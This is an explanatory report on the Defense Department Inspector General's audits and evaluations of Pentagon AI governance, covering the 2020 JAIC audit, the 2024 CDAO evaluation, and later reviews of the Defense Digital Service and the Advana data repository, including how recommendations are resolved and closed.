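# Audits of Pentagon AI governance by the Department of Defense Inspector General

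## The inspector general, the Pentagon's AI office and how recommendations work

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) is the Pentagon's internal watchdog. It examines the department's programs and publishes its findings, with recommendations to the officials in charge. Since 2020 it has reviewed the department's work on artificial intelligence (AI) several times. In 2020 it audited the governance and security of AI, when the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) was the department's central AI office. In 2024 it evaluated the strategy and policy work of JAIC's successor, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). It has mostly asked basic questions, such as whether the department has a common definition of AI, knows how many AI projects it runs, and protects the data in them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal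 agencies for Congress, also examines some of these issues.

Congress gave the DoD OIG strong powers to obtain information but little power to make anyone act on it, which limits how much its reviews can change.

### Powers and limits

The office operates under the Inspector General Act of 1978, now chapter 4 of title 5 of the United States Code. *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), a Congressional Research Service primer, describes inspectors general as intended to be independent, nonpartisan officials who prevent and detect waste, fraud and abuse. The President appoints the inspector general, subject to Senate confirmation. Under the U.S. Code's *Appointments* section, the choice should be based on integrity and professional ability, without regard to party.

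The inspector general's office is part of the department it audits, and the inspector general reports to the Secretary of Defense. In most agencies, the head supervises the inspector general, but the U.S. Code bars both the head and the next in rank from preventing or prohibiting the inspector general's work. The Pentagon is an exception under the Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General*, which gives the Secretary direct control over audits and investigations that require access to sensitive operational plans, intelligence or counterintelligence matters, certain criminal investigations, or anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The Secretary may halt such a review, even midway, after determining that national security requires it. The inspector general then has 30 days to send a statement to the responsible committees of Congress,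 and the Secretary has a further 30 days to give them the reasons.

A good deal of military AI falls in or near those categories. The exception has not kept the DoD OIG out of intelligence work altogether, though. A June 2026 memorandum, the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), lists one evaluation of how the defense intelligence agencies use human language technology and another of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency integrated Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI program. Both reports are classified, so the public knows little beyond their titles. ("DoW" stands for Department of War, a secondary title that the department and its inspector general have used since an executive order of September 5, 2025. The inspector general's statutory name and authority are unchanged.)

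Access to records is the office's strongest power. The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* entitles an inspector general to timely access to all agency records and other materials that bear on the agency's programs. Only a law that expressly names the inspector general and limits this access can override the right. The DoD OIG can also subpoena documents and testimony from contractors and others outside the government, but not from federal agencies or their employees. If a Pentagon office unreasonably refuses a request, the remedy is to report the refusal to the Secretary and summarize it in the next regular report to Congress.

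The inspector general delivers those regular reports to the Secretary twice a year, by April 30 and October 31, and the Secretary forwards each one to Congress within 30 days, with comments. When the inspector general reports particularly serious or flagrant problems, the Secretary must forward the report within seven days. The inspector general must send each individual recommendation directly to the congressional committees with jurisdiction as well as to the Secretary, and must post it online within three days of submitting it in final form, unless another law forbids disclosure.

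None of this allows the inspector general to order a change. The U.S. Code's *Duties and responsibilities* section only requires the inspector general to recommend corrective action and report on progress in carrying it out. A 1994 law, printed alongside the reporting rules in Title 5 of the Code, gives the head of an agency six months to decide what to do about the findings in an inspector general's audit report, and twelve months from the report's date to finish doing it. If the agency takes longer, the only penalty is that the matter appears in each semiannual report until the agency finishes, and the force of that penalty depends on whether anyone in Congress reads the list and cares. The timetable also refers only to audit reports and does not mention evaluations, and the DoD OIG's 2024 review of the CDAO was an evaluation.

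The President has a stronger power, which is to remove an inspector general after giving written notice, as the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Oversight of Offices of Inspector General* explains. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed Robert Storch, the Defense Department's inspector general, along with the inspector general for Veterans Affairs and others, according to Shane's *VA, DOD oversight questioned after Trump inspector general firings* (2025). The DoD OIG had no Senate-confirmed head for the next eleven months. Platte Moring took over on December 22, 2025, as the tenth Senate-confirmed inspector general, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Platte Moring Assumes the Role of Department of Defense Inspector General* (2025).

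The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith (Goldsmith (2026), in *Inspectors General Live!*) points to some evidence of how independent the office has remained under Moring, a September 2026 report on the Iran war that Moring issued with two other inspectors general. It disclosed a strategic shortfall in munitions after Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth had denied news accounts of one. Goldsmith's short explanation is that Congress required the report, through a statute that obliges inspectors general to report quarterly on overseas operations lasting more than 60 days. The case is less reassuring for other subjects, because no such mandate covers reviews that the inspector general opens at the office's own discretion, and an inspector general under pressure could choose never to open them.

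### Audits and evaluations

Most of the DoD OIG's published reviews are either audits or evaluations, which follow different professional standards. Audits must meet the government auditing standards set by the Comptroller General, who heads GAO. GAO also conducts its own audits at the Pentagon, and by law, inspectors general are to monitor GAO's work to avoid duplicating it.

An evaluation follows the *Quality Standards for Inspection and Evaluation*, which the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency publishes. The standards call for adequate planning and sufficient, competent and relevant evidence. Evidence is sufficient if it would lead a reasonable person to sustain the findings.

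The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) is based on memoranda, strategies, draft policies, meeting records and interviews with officials from four offices. Its account of methods mentions no test of an AI system. Such evidence can show that a policy is two years late or that officials disagree about who is responsible for what, but it is little help in judging whether the department's AI works.

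### From draft report to closed recommendation

Recommendation 1.b from the same evaluation illustrates the process. The DoD OIG first sent the CDAO a draft report and asked for written comments. The recommendation called on the head of the CDAO to work with the department's Director of Administration and Management to sort through existing guidance, decide which documents to cancel or absorb, and then approve two overdue policies. One was a directive that would serve as the CDAO's charter, and the other was an instruction on data, analytics and AI activities across the department.

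John Turner, the CDAO's acting deputy chief for policy, replied on September 17, 2024. The DoD OIG calls such a reply "management comments" and prints it in the final report. Turner neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation, but he wrote that the CDAO would issue the instruction and define the key AI terms in it.

On that basis the DoD OIG assigned a status in the final report of November 14, 2024. There are three possibilities:

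- **Unresolved:** the DoD OIG and management have no agreed action.
- **Resolved:** management has agreed to carry out the recommendation, or has proposed action that would deal with the underlying finding.
- **Closed:** the DoD OIG has verified that management carried out the agreed action.

A resolved recommendation is still open and may not have led to any changes yet. Turner had never formally agreed to Recommendation 1.b, but it became "resolved and open" because proposing suitable action was enough.

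The DoD Inspector General asked the CDAO to report within 90 days on what it had done or was doing to carry out the recommendation. The DoD OIG would close the recommendation once it had verified that the CDAO had published both the directive and the instruction, and that they included the key AI terminology. The existing drafts of both documents were not enough to close it.

Recommendation 1.a, from the same report, was already closed by the day of publication. It asked for a plan to carry out the department's 2023 strategy for adopting data, analytics and AI. CDAO staff supplied a finished document while the report was still in draft, and the DoD OIG decided that it met the intent of the recommendation. The recommendation had also required the plan to define key terms, but Turner argued that definitions belonged in formal policy, and the DoD OIG made them a condition for closing 1.b instead.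 The DoD OIG can therefore close a recommendation when it considers the purpose met, even if the office hasn't done everything in the original text. Readers can check what the office did in the response printed beneath the recommendation.

Recommendation 1.b was still open more than nineteen months later. In the June 2026 memorandum, the DoW Office of Inspector General included the 2024 evaluation among five reports whose open recommendations it planned to follow up on.

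### The AI office and its names

The inspector general addresses recommendations to named offices, and the Pentagon's AI office has changed its name, its composition and its place in the hierarchy since the first audit. The department set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in 2018. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, Congress made the center responsible for a detailed strategic plan to move AI technologies into operational use.

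On December 8, 2021, the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered JAIC, the Office of Advancing Analytics, the department's Chief Data Officer, and the Defense Digital Service to merge into the CDAO, according to the DoD Inspector General. The CDAO declared itself ready for initial operations on February 1, 2022. It took over its predecessors' duties and became the lead office for AI strategy and policy. It was also to provide digital infrastructure for the military services, agencies and other organizations within the department, and to spread proven AI tools.

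The CDAO at first reported directly to the deputy secretary. On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved it under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The stated purpose, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), was to carry out the White House's instruction to drive AI adoption in the department. Some analysts warned that the extra layer could bury the department's AI work. But Andrew Mapes, then the CDAO's acting principal deputy, said in an interview for Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had made AI more prominent, and that the CDAO could concentrate on delivering tools now that it no longer had to maintain its own business office. Mapes was defending a reorganization of his own office, and he gave no figures for any gain in speed.

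On November 13, 2026, the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) relays the official assurance that existing programs, solicitations and partnerships would continue without interruption. The new name follows a September executive order telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." The renaming does not mark a technical milestone or change existing law on AI.

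The office's website was then redesigned, and on November 24 the trade publication DefenseScoop reported that basic information had gone missing from it. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) says that the leadership page now listed only Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, and Mapes, the principal deputy, although earlier versions had named other officials. Pentagon spokespersons declined to confirm who directed the Maven Smart System, the department's flagship AI platform for command and control, and gave no updated account of the office's structure. An anonymous source told Vincent that the previous Maven director had left that role and suggested that several other senior posts were vacant. Anyone can check the website, but these staffing claims rest on one person's word. The missing names should hardly hinder the DoD OIG,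 which has its own right of access to staff and records. Companies, service members and outside researchers have no such right, so it has become harder for them to find out who answers for a program or an overdue recommendation.

### Responsible AI

"Responsible AI" is the department's name for its ethical commitments on AI and for the tools and staff meant to put them into practice. In February 2020 the department adopted five principles, which state that its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. People must exercise judgment over AI systems and remain answerable for them, take deliberate steps to limit unintended bias, be able to understand and audit how a system was built, test it for a well-defined use, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in ways they did not intend. In 2021 the department added six tenets for carrying out the principles, which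 cover governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition lifecycle, the validation of requirements, the wider responsible AI ecosystem, and the workforce. A strategy and implementation pathway followed in June 2022, and the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) still listed it among the strategies guiding the department's adoption of AI. One product of that strategy is the Responsible AI Toolkit, a process that project teams can use to identify, track and improve how well their work matches the principles. The DoD Inspector General quotes the CDAO's own description of this process as voluntary. Auditors measure conduct against requirements, and a team that does not use the toolkit has not violated one.

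## The 2020 audit of AI governance and security

When the DoD OIG's auditors began work in April 2019, they planned to look for gaps in the Pentagon's governance and protection of its AI, and in the ownership rights to AI data and technology. They soon found that the Pentagon had no department-wide governance framework to examine. Each component (a military service, agency or other organization within the department) was developing AI projects on its own. According to the DoD OIG's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020), the auditors therefore changed their objective to assessing how far the department had got in creating a framework and standards, and whether components were protecting AI data and technology from cyber threats. The new objective did not include ownership rights.

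The final report, DODIG-2020-098, is dated June 29, 2020. The public version has many passages blacked out, mostly in the half on security.

### How the auditors chose six projects

The auditors needed a list of AI projects from which to draw a sample. In March 2019, the Pentagon's Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE) gave them a list of 456 projects, some of which were no longer running. CAPE had started compiling the list in April 2018. In April 2019, the auditors asked 23 components for up-to-date lists, which totaled 446 projects. Although the totals were close, the DoD OIG judged CAPE's list too unreliable to establish how many AI projects the department had.

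The auditors sorted the 446 projects into six groups: the Army, the Navy, the Marine Corps, the Air Force, defense agencies, and research and academia. They put the projects in random order with Excel and took the first one in each group. If a project did not meet Congress's definition of AI, or held no Defense Department data, they moved on to the next. They selected one project at each of the four services and two at contractors, one working for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) and the other for the Strategic Capabilities Office (SCO), which manages prototyping projects.

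The DoD OIG describes its sample of six projects out of 446 as nonstatistical, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of the department's AI projects had weak security. The screening for Defense Department data also seems to have been loose. Officials at the Army and Air Force sites said their projects were using publicly available data, and a project lead at the Navy site said its project was not yet using any of the department's data. Those three sites did have security weaknesses, but the weaknesses exposed less than the report's warnings about stolen military technology might suggest.

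### What JAIC had not yet built

The auditors concluded that, as of March 2020, JAIC still needed to put six things into its governance framework:

- a standard definition of AI, with a review at least once a year
- a security classification guide, which tells staff what information to protect and how to mark it
- a process for keeping an accurate account of AI projects
- a way for components to share data and tools
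- standards for legal and privacy questions
- a strategy for components to collaborate on similar projects

Four of the six also appeared in *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2019 report by the RAND Corporation, a research organization. JAIC had commissioned it a year earlier, after Congress required a study of the department's AI.

JAIC officials attributed the delay to their lack of authority to coordinate AI work across the department. The center had existed since June 2018, but the Deputy Secretary of Defense did not make its director the senior official for coordinating AI until October 2019. Before then, the officials said, they had concentrated on replacing temporary staff with permanent ones, on disaster relief and predictive maintenance projects, and on ethical principles.

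That explains much of the delay, but not all of it. The memorandum that gave the director the new role also set a March 2020 deadline for a formal governance structure, which JAIC missed. C4ISRNET's *Watchdog finds the Pentagon needs to improve artificial intelligence project management* (2020) noted that the DoD OIG had redacted the new target date. A timeline at the back of the audit leaves one date unredacted. The department's Chief Information Officer (DoD CIO), who had set up JAIC and answered the audit on its director's behalf, expected the center to have a framework fully in place by June 30, 2020, one day after the report was dated.

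The DoD CIO's office also complained that the audit understated JAIC's work over the previous year, according to FedScoop's *The DOD needs to define AI and protect its data better*. In its reply, the office cited an implementation plan with an executive steering group, a working group and nine subcommittees. The DoD OIG acknowledged that JAIC had made some progress but kept its recommendations. That was reasonable, because a plan for committees did not supply any of the six missing pieces.

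### Why an inventory needs a definition

The department had no common definition of AI, which made its AI projects hard to count. Congress had told the Secretary of Defense to establish one by August 2019, but none existed by March 2020, and the components the auditors visited each used their own. The Army AI Task Force's definition required a system to learn on its own and use machine learning. The Navy and Air Force definitions covered machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, which could include software that does not learn. An SCO official defined AI as "the rapid use of broad information to inform analytic decision making," which would also cover much ordinary data analysis.

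Officials in the same organization could also disagree about what counted as AI. At the Air Force Research Laboratory, a technical manager counted a missile project as AI because it used autonomous technology and algorithms. The project's own manager said it was an autonomy project that flew predefined formations, not AI, so whether it appeared in an inventory could depend on who filled in the form.

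A contractor at the Office of Naval Research called an unmanned vehicle project AI, but the office's AI portfolio lead called it an autonomy project that used AI to identify sensor images. Both agreed that the vehicle used AI, so a definition of the technology alone wouldn't have settled whether it was an AI project. The department also needed a rule for how much AI a project must contain to count as one.

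The auditors also found that some projects in their own sample, which components had reported as AI, did not meet the definition in the 2019 defense authorization act, so even the newer figure of 446 was not a validated count.

A poor inventory can lead to duplicated work. The Marine Corps was developing a tool to identify marines at risk of suicide, and a Marine Corps analyst told the auditors that the Army was also using data analytics for suicide prevention. The DoD OIG suggested that the two services could build one system together. In comments on the draft, Marine Corps officials wanted to add that they should do so only if it was technically feasible and a better use of money. The officials also conceded that the services could not see all of one another's projects.

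### The dispute over a standard definition

The DoD OIG's first recommendation called for a definition of AI. RAND had already argued that a definition would not help the department identify its AI investments or assess its need for talent, because the technology was changing quickly and its uses were hard to predict.

The DoD CIO partially agreed with the DoD OIG. The CIO accepted that a common definition mattered, especially for tracking AI spending, and said that the steering group had endorsed a January 2019 proposal from JAIC to use the definition in the department's 2018 AI strategy. But the CIO also cited RAND's doubts that a department-wide definition was feasible or useful, and argued that changing the definition would be counterproductive. The auditors answered that neither the CIO nor JAIC had told the components about the decision to use the 2018 definition, and that the CIO appeared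 to support both a common definition and RAND's case against having one. They left the recommendation unresolved.

The Navy's deputy chief of naval operations for information warfare warned that a single definition of AI could be too broad and, as a compromise, recommended dividing AI into types or tiers according to how people would use it. The Navy added that a definition used for oversight or funding should be detailed enough for the services to apply correctly. DTRA also favored tiers because it feared that a single definition could force even small research projects to meet every security standard. The DoD OIG agreed that a single definition could be too broad and that components needed more detail, but it rejected DTRA's concern because federal security guidance already lets organizations adapt controls to the risk.

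The DoD OIG had the stronger case on counting. RAND itself recommended that JAIC regularly review the department's AI investments, and such a review requires deciding what to include. RAND's point about the pace of change is a better objection to the call to update the definition at least annually. If the wording changes every year, a rise in the number of projects may reflect only the new wording.

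The argument over the classification guide was narrower. The DoD CIO agreed that the department needed comprehensive guidance and said that JAIC was writing a guide based on lessons from Project Maven's. But the CIO wanted the guide to cover only data "produced" for AI projects, and asked the auditors to delete the word "used." The CIO said that when JAIC worked with another organization's data, it would follow that organization's rules unless the data had been explicitly modified. The DoD OIG refused to delete the word because Congress had asked for guidance on all of the department's AI-related activities.

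The deleted word would have mattered to at least one project in the sample. The lead engineer on the Army project told the auditors that the missing guide was his biggest governance problem. He found it hard to tell when public information he used to develop AI became Defense Department data and needed more protection. A guide that covered only what a project produced might not have helped him.

### Security at the six sites

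The auditors found weaknesses at all six sites. They tested the services against the department's rules and the security controls that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for federal systems. They tested the contractors against a separate NIST standard for sensitive government information on private networks.

| Weakness | Where the auditors found it | Example |
|---|---|---|
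| Passwords and multifactor authentication | Marine Corps, Air Force, DTRA contractor | The Marine Corps analyst in charge saw no threat, because the system was offline and he trusted the staff |
| Monitoring of user activity | Army, Marine Corps, SCO contractor | The Marine Corps project had no full-time system administrator |
| Scanning for viruses and vulnerabilities | Both contractors | The SCO contractor's antivirus scans skipped subfolders |
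| Automatic lockouts | Air Force, both contractors | The SCO contractor's administrator set a 15-minute lock but never checked that it worked |
| Physical access | Army, Marine Corps, Navy, both contractors | Someone had left the master key to the Marine Corps server room on a desk |

The SCO contractor corrected the lockout setting during the auditors' visit and the virus scans soon afterward. The DoD OIG said the failures at the services occurred because they had no process for continually checking that security controls worked. It blamed the contractors' failures on the Pentagon offices responsible for the contracts, which had not verified compliance before awarding the work or while it was under way.

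The Navy rejected the finding about its site. It argued that the physical measure the auditors wanted was an optional enhancement at the security level it had assigned to the site's systems, and that neither department nor Navy policy required it. The DoD OIG replied that organizations must add to the minimum controls when local risks call for it, and that the site would need the measure once it began handling the department's data. The reply is sensible advice about the future, but it doesn't show that the Navy had broken a rule at the time of the visit.

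The Army made a similar complaint. The general in charge of its site said the auditors had promised at their exit briefing to treat the problems as points to consider rather than findings until the facility handled classified data. The DoD OIG kept the finding on monitoring, noting that the project might use sensitive information later and that the Army needed to monitor all users regularly.

SCO's director disagreed with one recommendation, also about physical access. The director wrote that NIST did not require the measure and that the contractor's building already had guards around the clock, badge readers and double-locked doors, so the extra expense was not prudent. The auditors answered that these protected the building but left a gap around the equipment that held the data, where an insider with permission to enter could act unobserved. They said SCO could instead have its chief information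 officer sign a statement accepting the risk. The public version of the report redacts the measure, so readers can't judge whether it was worth the cost.

These were all general rules for information technology, as the DoD OIG acknowledged. FedScoop called the controls basic. The auditors did not report testing whether an attacker could corrupt a model's training data, trick the model with misleading inputs or extract information from it, so a project could have passed every check in the table with a model that was easy to trick.

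The director of the Army AI Task Force raised this gap in comments on the draft. The director wrote that AI systems have weaknesses that ordinary computer systems lack, and that nobody can predict their behavior in every situation, which adversaries could exploit. Attackers might also reverse engineer a model to learn its flaws or recover aspects of the data used to build it. The director recommended that JAIC work with NIST on protections for these specific vulnerabilities, and that critical systems keep those protections throughout a model's life. The DoD OIG replied that the classification guide should address the concerns. That is a weak answer, because a classification guide specifies which information to protect and does nothing to make a model harder to deceive.

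### What became of the recommendations

The report made 34 recommendations. When it was published, 3 were closed, 23 were resolved but still open, and 8 were unresolved. The total overstates the number of separate problems because the DoD OIG sent the same five security recommendations to each of the four services, regardless of which weaknesses it had found there, and counted them as 20. Five of the eight unresolved recommendations were the Navy's, because it had disputed the physical security finding without answering the recommendations individually. The other three concerned the definition, the classification guide and SCO's physical security measure.

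The DoD CIO promised to review the department's AI projects with all components twice a year, starting in mid-2020. Guidance from August 2019 already required components to report AI investments in an annual budget document. The DoD CIO also said that JAIC had designed a Joint Common Foundation, a shared environment that would give developers data, source code, models and computing power at several levels of classification. The auditors had written that, as of March 2020, JAIC had taken no steps to develop such a repository. They accepted the plan but would not close the recommendation until the repository existed and JAIC had told components how it would keep the contents up to date.

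For legal and privacy questions, the DoD CIO offered standard operating procedures instead of a single standard, reasoning that every case is different. The DoD OIG accepted this too and asked for a signed copy.

The auditors wanted very different evidence on security from different services. They asked the Marine Corps for documents such as system settings and monitoring notes from the site. The Air Force responded to all five of its recommendations by promising to issue a memorandum by July 1, 2020, reminding officials to follow existing security guidance. The DoD OIG said it would close those recommendations after seeing the memorandum, which would prove that the Air Force had issued the reminder but not that officials had made any security changes.

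Nine months later, the DoD OIG's *Compendium of Open Office of Inspector General Recommendations* (2021) listed only three recommendations from this audit as open under the DoD CIO as of March 31, 2021: the shared repository, the legal and privacy standards, and the collaboration strategy. The list does not include the definition, the classification guide, the baseline inventory or the process for tracking projects. The DoD OIG had probably closed those recommendations, but the compendium does not explain why they are absent or describe what JAIC provided.

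In 2024 the DoD OIG again asked the department to define key AI terms, so if it had closed its earlier recommendation on the definition, the solution did not last or did not go far enough. The inventory issue also continued, with GAO reviewing the department's AI inventory in 2022.

The DoD OIG occasionally closes recommendations that nobody has carried out. Its *Compendium of Open Office of Inspector General Recommendations* (2022) reports 17 such closures since the previous edition, 14 of them tied to the end of operations in Afghanistan and none under the DoD CIO. So the OIG apparently did not close the recommendations on the repository, the legal standards or the collaboration strategy in that way during the year to March 2022. An undated federal listing of open recommendations no longer includes any of the seven addressed to JAIC, but it does not give closing dates or show whether the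 Joint Common Foundation ever met the auditors' conditions.

The same listing shows three of the audit's security recommendations still open, on passwords, monitoring and the protection of server rooms. Their tracking codes suggest they are the three that the Marine Corps had not completed as of June 2020. Separate undated entries, which may be older, show four more as open under a code that appears to be the Air Force's. The Navy's five recommendations and SCO's disputed one are missing from the listing. That is the only sign that they were closed, and it does not show whether each office accepted the recommendations or the DoD OIG accepted its objection.

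## Reviews of the Chief Digital and AI Office, 2024 to 2026

In early 2024 the DoD OIG began evaluating the CDAO, which had taken over JAIC's work two years earlier. The OIG started the review on its own initiative, a spokeswoman said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon IG office shares new details about its unfolding evaluation* (2024). The evaluators planned to assess how well the CDAO developed AI strategy and policy and acquired and developed AI products and services. The CDAO said it welcomed the evaluation.

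The evaluators later dropped the products and services because they had found that basic strategy and policy documents were still missing and decided to concentrate on those, according to the final report. The DoD OIG said only that it would consider a separate evaluation of acquisition in the future. The report, DODIG-2025-039, dated November 14, 2024, still has "Acquisition Process" in its title, but it has no findings on what the CDAO bought or whether any of it worked.

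### Three overdue documents

The implementation plan for the department's November 2023 AI adoption strategy, the CDAO's charter, and the instruction on data, analytics and AI activities were all still drafts in June 2024.

CDAO officials said the plan was late because the strategy had taken longer than expected. The report calls the plan overdue but cites no deadline for it. The CDAO had expected to publish guidance within two months, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon's CDAO Developing Guidance To Implement New AI Strategy*, which added that the guidance would be a set of best practices rather than a traditional implementation plan.

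Some of the work had started without a finished plan. A working group from 44 defense organizations met in March and May 2024 and issued a work plan for measuring whether the strategy was having any effect. The group was to report at the end of the fiscal year to the CDAO Council, which oversees data governance and AI adoption.

The charter was more clearly late. In February 2022, the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered the CDAO and the Office of the Director of Administration and Management to issue it by June 1. Two years after the deadline, officials blamed the delay on the amount of coordination required across the department and a shortage of policy staff in the administration office.

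Without a charter, the CDAO and the DoD CIO disagreed about their responsibilities. In a 2022 memorandum, the deputy secretary had told the CDAO to create "enabling digital infrastructure and services" for components developing AI, but the DoD CIO was already responsible for the department's information systems. The two offices understood "infrastructure" differently, particularly for cloud systems that include AI, and both worried that their duties might overlap.

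The offices had begun to resolve some of these issues before the evaluation ended. In March 2024 the DoD CIO transferred two older data-sharing policies to the CDAO, and the offices were jointly developing a database to define and track AI spending.

The evaluators also found more than 60 directives, memoranda and other authoritative documents still assigned to the four organizations that had merged into the CDAO. The draft charter and instruction would cancel or absorb only six of these documents.

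The report gives convincing evidence of the confusion but much less evidence of harm. It concludes that the department "may not be effectively implementing or achieving the full benefits of AI," but it does not identify any failed project or wasted money that resulted from the missing documents.

The evaluators listed the Responsible AI Toolkit among the documents they reviewed and interviewed officials from the Pentagon's privacy and civil liberties office, but they did not test the toolkit. The report describes the toolkit's purpose but does not give the number of teams that had used it or examine whether it had changed any of their projects.

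### The CDAO's objection

Turner, the CDAO's acting policy chief, objected to the claim that the CDAO might be unable to manage the strategy without an approved plan. He wrote that the office had already emailed implementation guidance to data leaders across the department and that the working group was following it. He argued that the guidance needed no formal approval because the department had approved and signed the strategy, which gave the CDAO authority to carry it out.

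The DoD OIG replied that his objection was moot because the CDAO had since supplied the finished guidance, and it closed the recommendation for a plan without deciding whether he was right. The CDAO said it had already been using an earlier version of that guidance for months. The report does not describe what changed between the two versions, so it is hard to judge how serious the original problem was. The recommendation on the charter and the instruction stayed open because the department had published neither.

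Turner's letter dates the email to March 12, 2023, and the DoD OIG repeated "March 2023" in its summary of his comments. The year is almost certainly wrong. The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) did not receive clearance for publication until June 27, 2023. The recommendation updates for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) say that the CDAO shared the guidance in March 2024, the same month as the working group's first recorded meeting. On that date, the CDAO had been using the guidance for about three months when the evaluators finished work, not fifteen. (The DoD OIG seems to have made a similar slip. It dates the start of the evaluation to January 2023, although the project has a 2024 number and DefenseScoop described the announcement as recent in March 2024.)

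Turner conceded that the DoD OIG had made "a credible claim" about the department missing the full benefits of AI, but he blamed the department's siloed structure and asked for the report to say so. The DoD OIG refused because it had not gathered evidence on that question. That was fair, although the DoD OIG's own explanation for the missing benefits was also largely an inference.

### The charter and the missing instruction

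The charter took effect on November 18, 2024, four days after the report's date. David Edwards, who directs the DoD OIG's intelligence evaluations division, told Federal News Network that his office had helped speed it up. That is plausible, since the evaluators saw the CDAO increase its efforts after they arrived. But defense officials had told GAO in September that they expected to publish the charter by October, so it was probably close to finished.

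The Department of Defense charter *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024) changed the disputed phrase. The CDAO now creates "enabling digital services," which the charter defines as things like code, data, applications, training and technical guidance. The charter mentions "infrastructure" only in a weaker clause about helping components use it. The DoD CIO seems to have won most of that argument.

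The charter did much less to clear up older documents, canceling only four memoranda and the 2017 charter of the Defense Digital Service. The new charter's one-page glossary lists only acronyms, so the AI definitions that the DoD OIG wanted were left for the instruction. The charter also soon went out of date. It had the CDAO reporting directly to the Secretary of Defense, but the CDAO moved under the research and engineering office in August 2025, and the department then ordered a revision.

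The instruction, drafted as DoD Instruction 8410.dd, has taken longer. In late 2024 it was under review at Washington Headquarters Services, which handles administration for the Pentagon, and Edwards expected it "shortly." GAO was waiting for what officials called a "Capstone Directive" on components' roles in AI, which may be the same document. The CDAO had not published that directive by August 2025. The DoD OIG's recommendation was still open in June 2026, so either the department had not issued the instruction or the DoD OIG had not yet accepted it.

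### The Defense Digital Service

The Defense Digital Service, one of the four organizations merged into the CDAO, hired software engineers and other specialists from the private sector on two-year contracts to fix technical problems. The DoD OIG's *Audit of the Defense Digital Service Support of DoD Programs and Operations* (2024) examined 10 of the 92 projects and other engagements the service had begun between 2015 and July 2021. Five had met their purpose, but the service had not kept adequate records to show whether the other five had. The audit also confirmed a hotline complaint that the service's directors had improperly granted themselves waivers from department policy, which let staff put sensitive unclassified information on unauthorized cloud and collaboration tools. Directors could request waivers, but the office that issued a policy had to approve any waiver from it.

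The auditors said this had increased the risk of a compromise. They did not establish that one had occurred, and in one of their 15 recommendations they asked the CDAO to find out. They also recommended a records program, a proper waiver process, and a check of every tool the service had used since 2015. When the report was published in May 2024, seven recommendations were resolved and eight were not. The CDAO's own chief information officer was responsible for seven of the unresolved ones. The CDAO had agreed with those seven but had not said what it would do about them. As of February 2026, the DoD OIG's entry on the federal oversight website still listed all 15 as open.

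### Data controls on Advana

Advana, short for "advancing analytics," is a repository that holds data from across the department and includes tools, some of them AI, that officials use to analyze it. It also absorbed key parts of the Joint Common Foundation, the shared AI development environment that JAIC had promised the auditors in 2020. The CDAO told GAO in September 2025 that it no longer supported the foundation.

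By May 2025 Advana held about 65.7 petabytes of data and drew on 437 systems belonging to at least 55 organizations. The DoD OIG's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository*, published on May 7, 2026, covers the 387 nonfinancial systems, because independent accounting firms already audit the other 50. Interface controls are checks meant to ensure that data sent from one system to another arrives complete, accurate and on time.

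The auditors tested 20 controls and found 15 effective. That sounds better than it was, since 10 of the 15 only required the CDAO to have policies and procedures for a subject. The other five dealt with managing accounts, agreements between systems, checking incoming data, handling errors and retaining information. The auditors reported these weaknesses:

- The CDAO had no data-sharing agreement for 78 of the 387 systems.
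- Access forms for 26 of 29 users with special privileges were inaccurate or incomplete. Fourteen were for contractors whose listed access had expired, in one case in May 2019.
- The CDAO's access policy did not require periodic reviews of ordinary users' accounts, so people who no longer needed access could keep it by logging in occasionally.
- Advana did not check incoming nonfinancial data for errors such as values outside an acceptable range, although the CDAO had such checks for financial systems.
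- When a transfer failed, Advana did not automatically alert the owner of the source system unless the owner had signed up for notices.

CDAO officials blamed staff turnover and shortages for some of this. They also said they had not thought the federal standards applied to every system. The DoD OIG warned that bad data could mislead leaders deciding, for example, when to restock munitions, but senior leaders' staff could name only a few cases in which leaders routinely used the nonfinancial data. The auditors did not check the accuracy of the data in the source systems or of Advana's outputs, so the audit shows that protection against errors was weak but not how many errors there were.

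The Deputy Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering responded on behalf of the CDAO, which by then was part of that office. The deputy under secretary rejected four of the 12 recommendations and accepted seven, one of them only in principle. The public version redacts the response to the remaining one. The DoD OIG considered only two recommendations resolved because the CDAO's responses to the other five it accepted did not fully address the problem.

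The individual disputes stemmed from a disagreement about what Advana is. The CDAO described it as a set of tools that people across the department use to build their own data connections. On that view, the people who build a connection should check its data, with advice from those responsible for the source. The CDAO added that every major defense data system contains inaccurate or incomplete data and that no general solution would fix this. The DoD OIG answered that federal standards make the platform's owner responsible for checking the data that enters it. The OIG was concerned with dedicated links between systems, not every connection a user might build.

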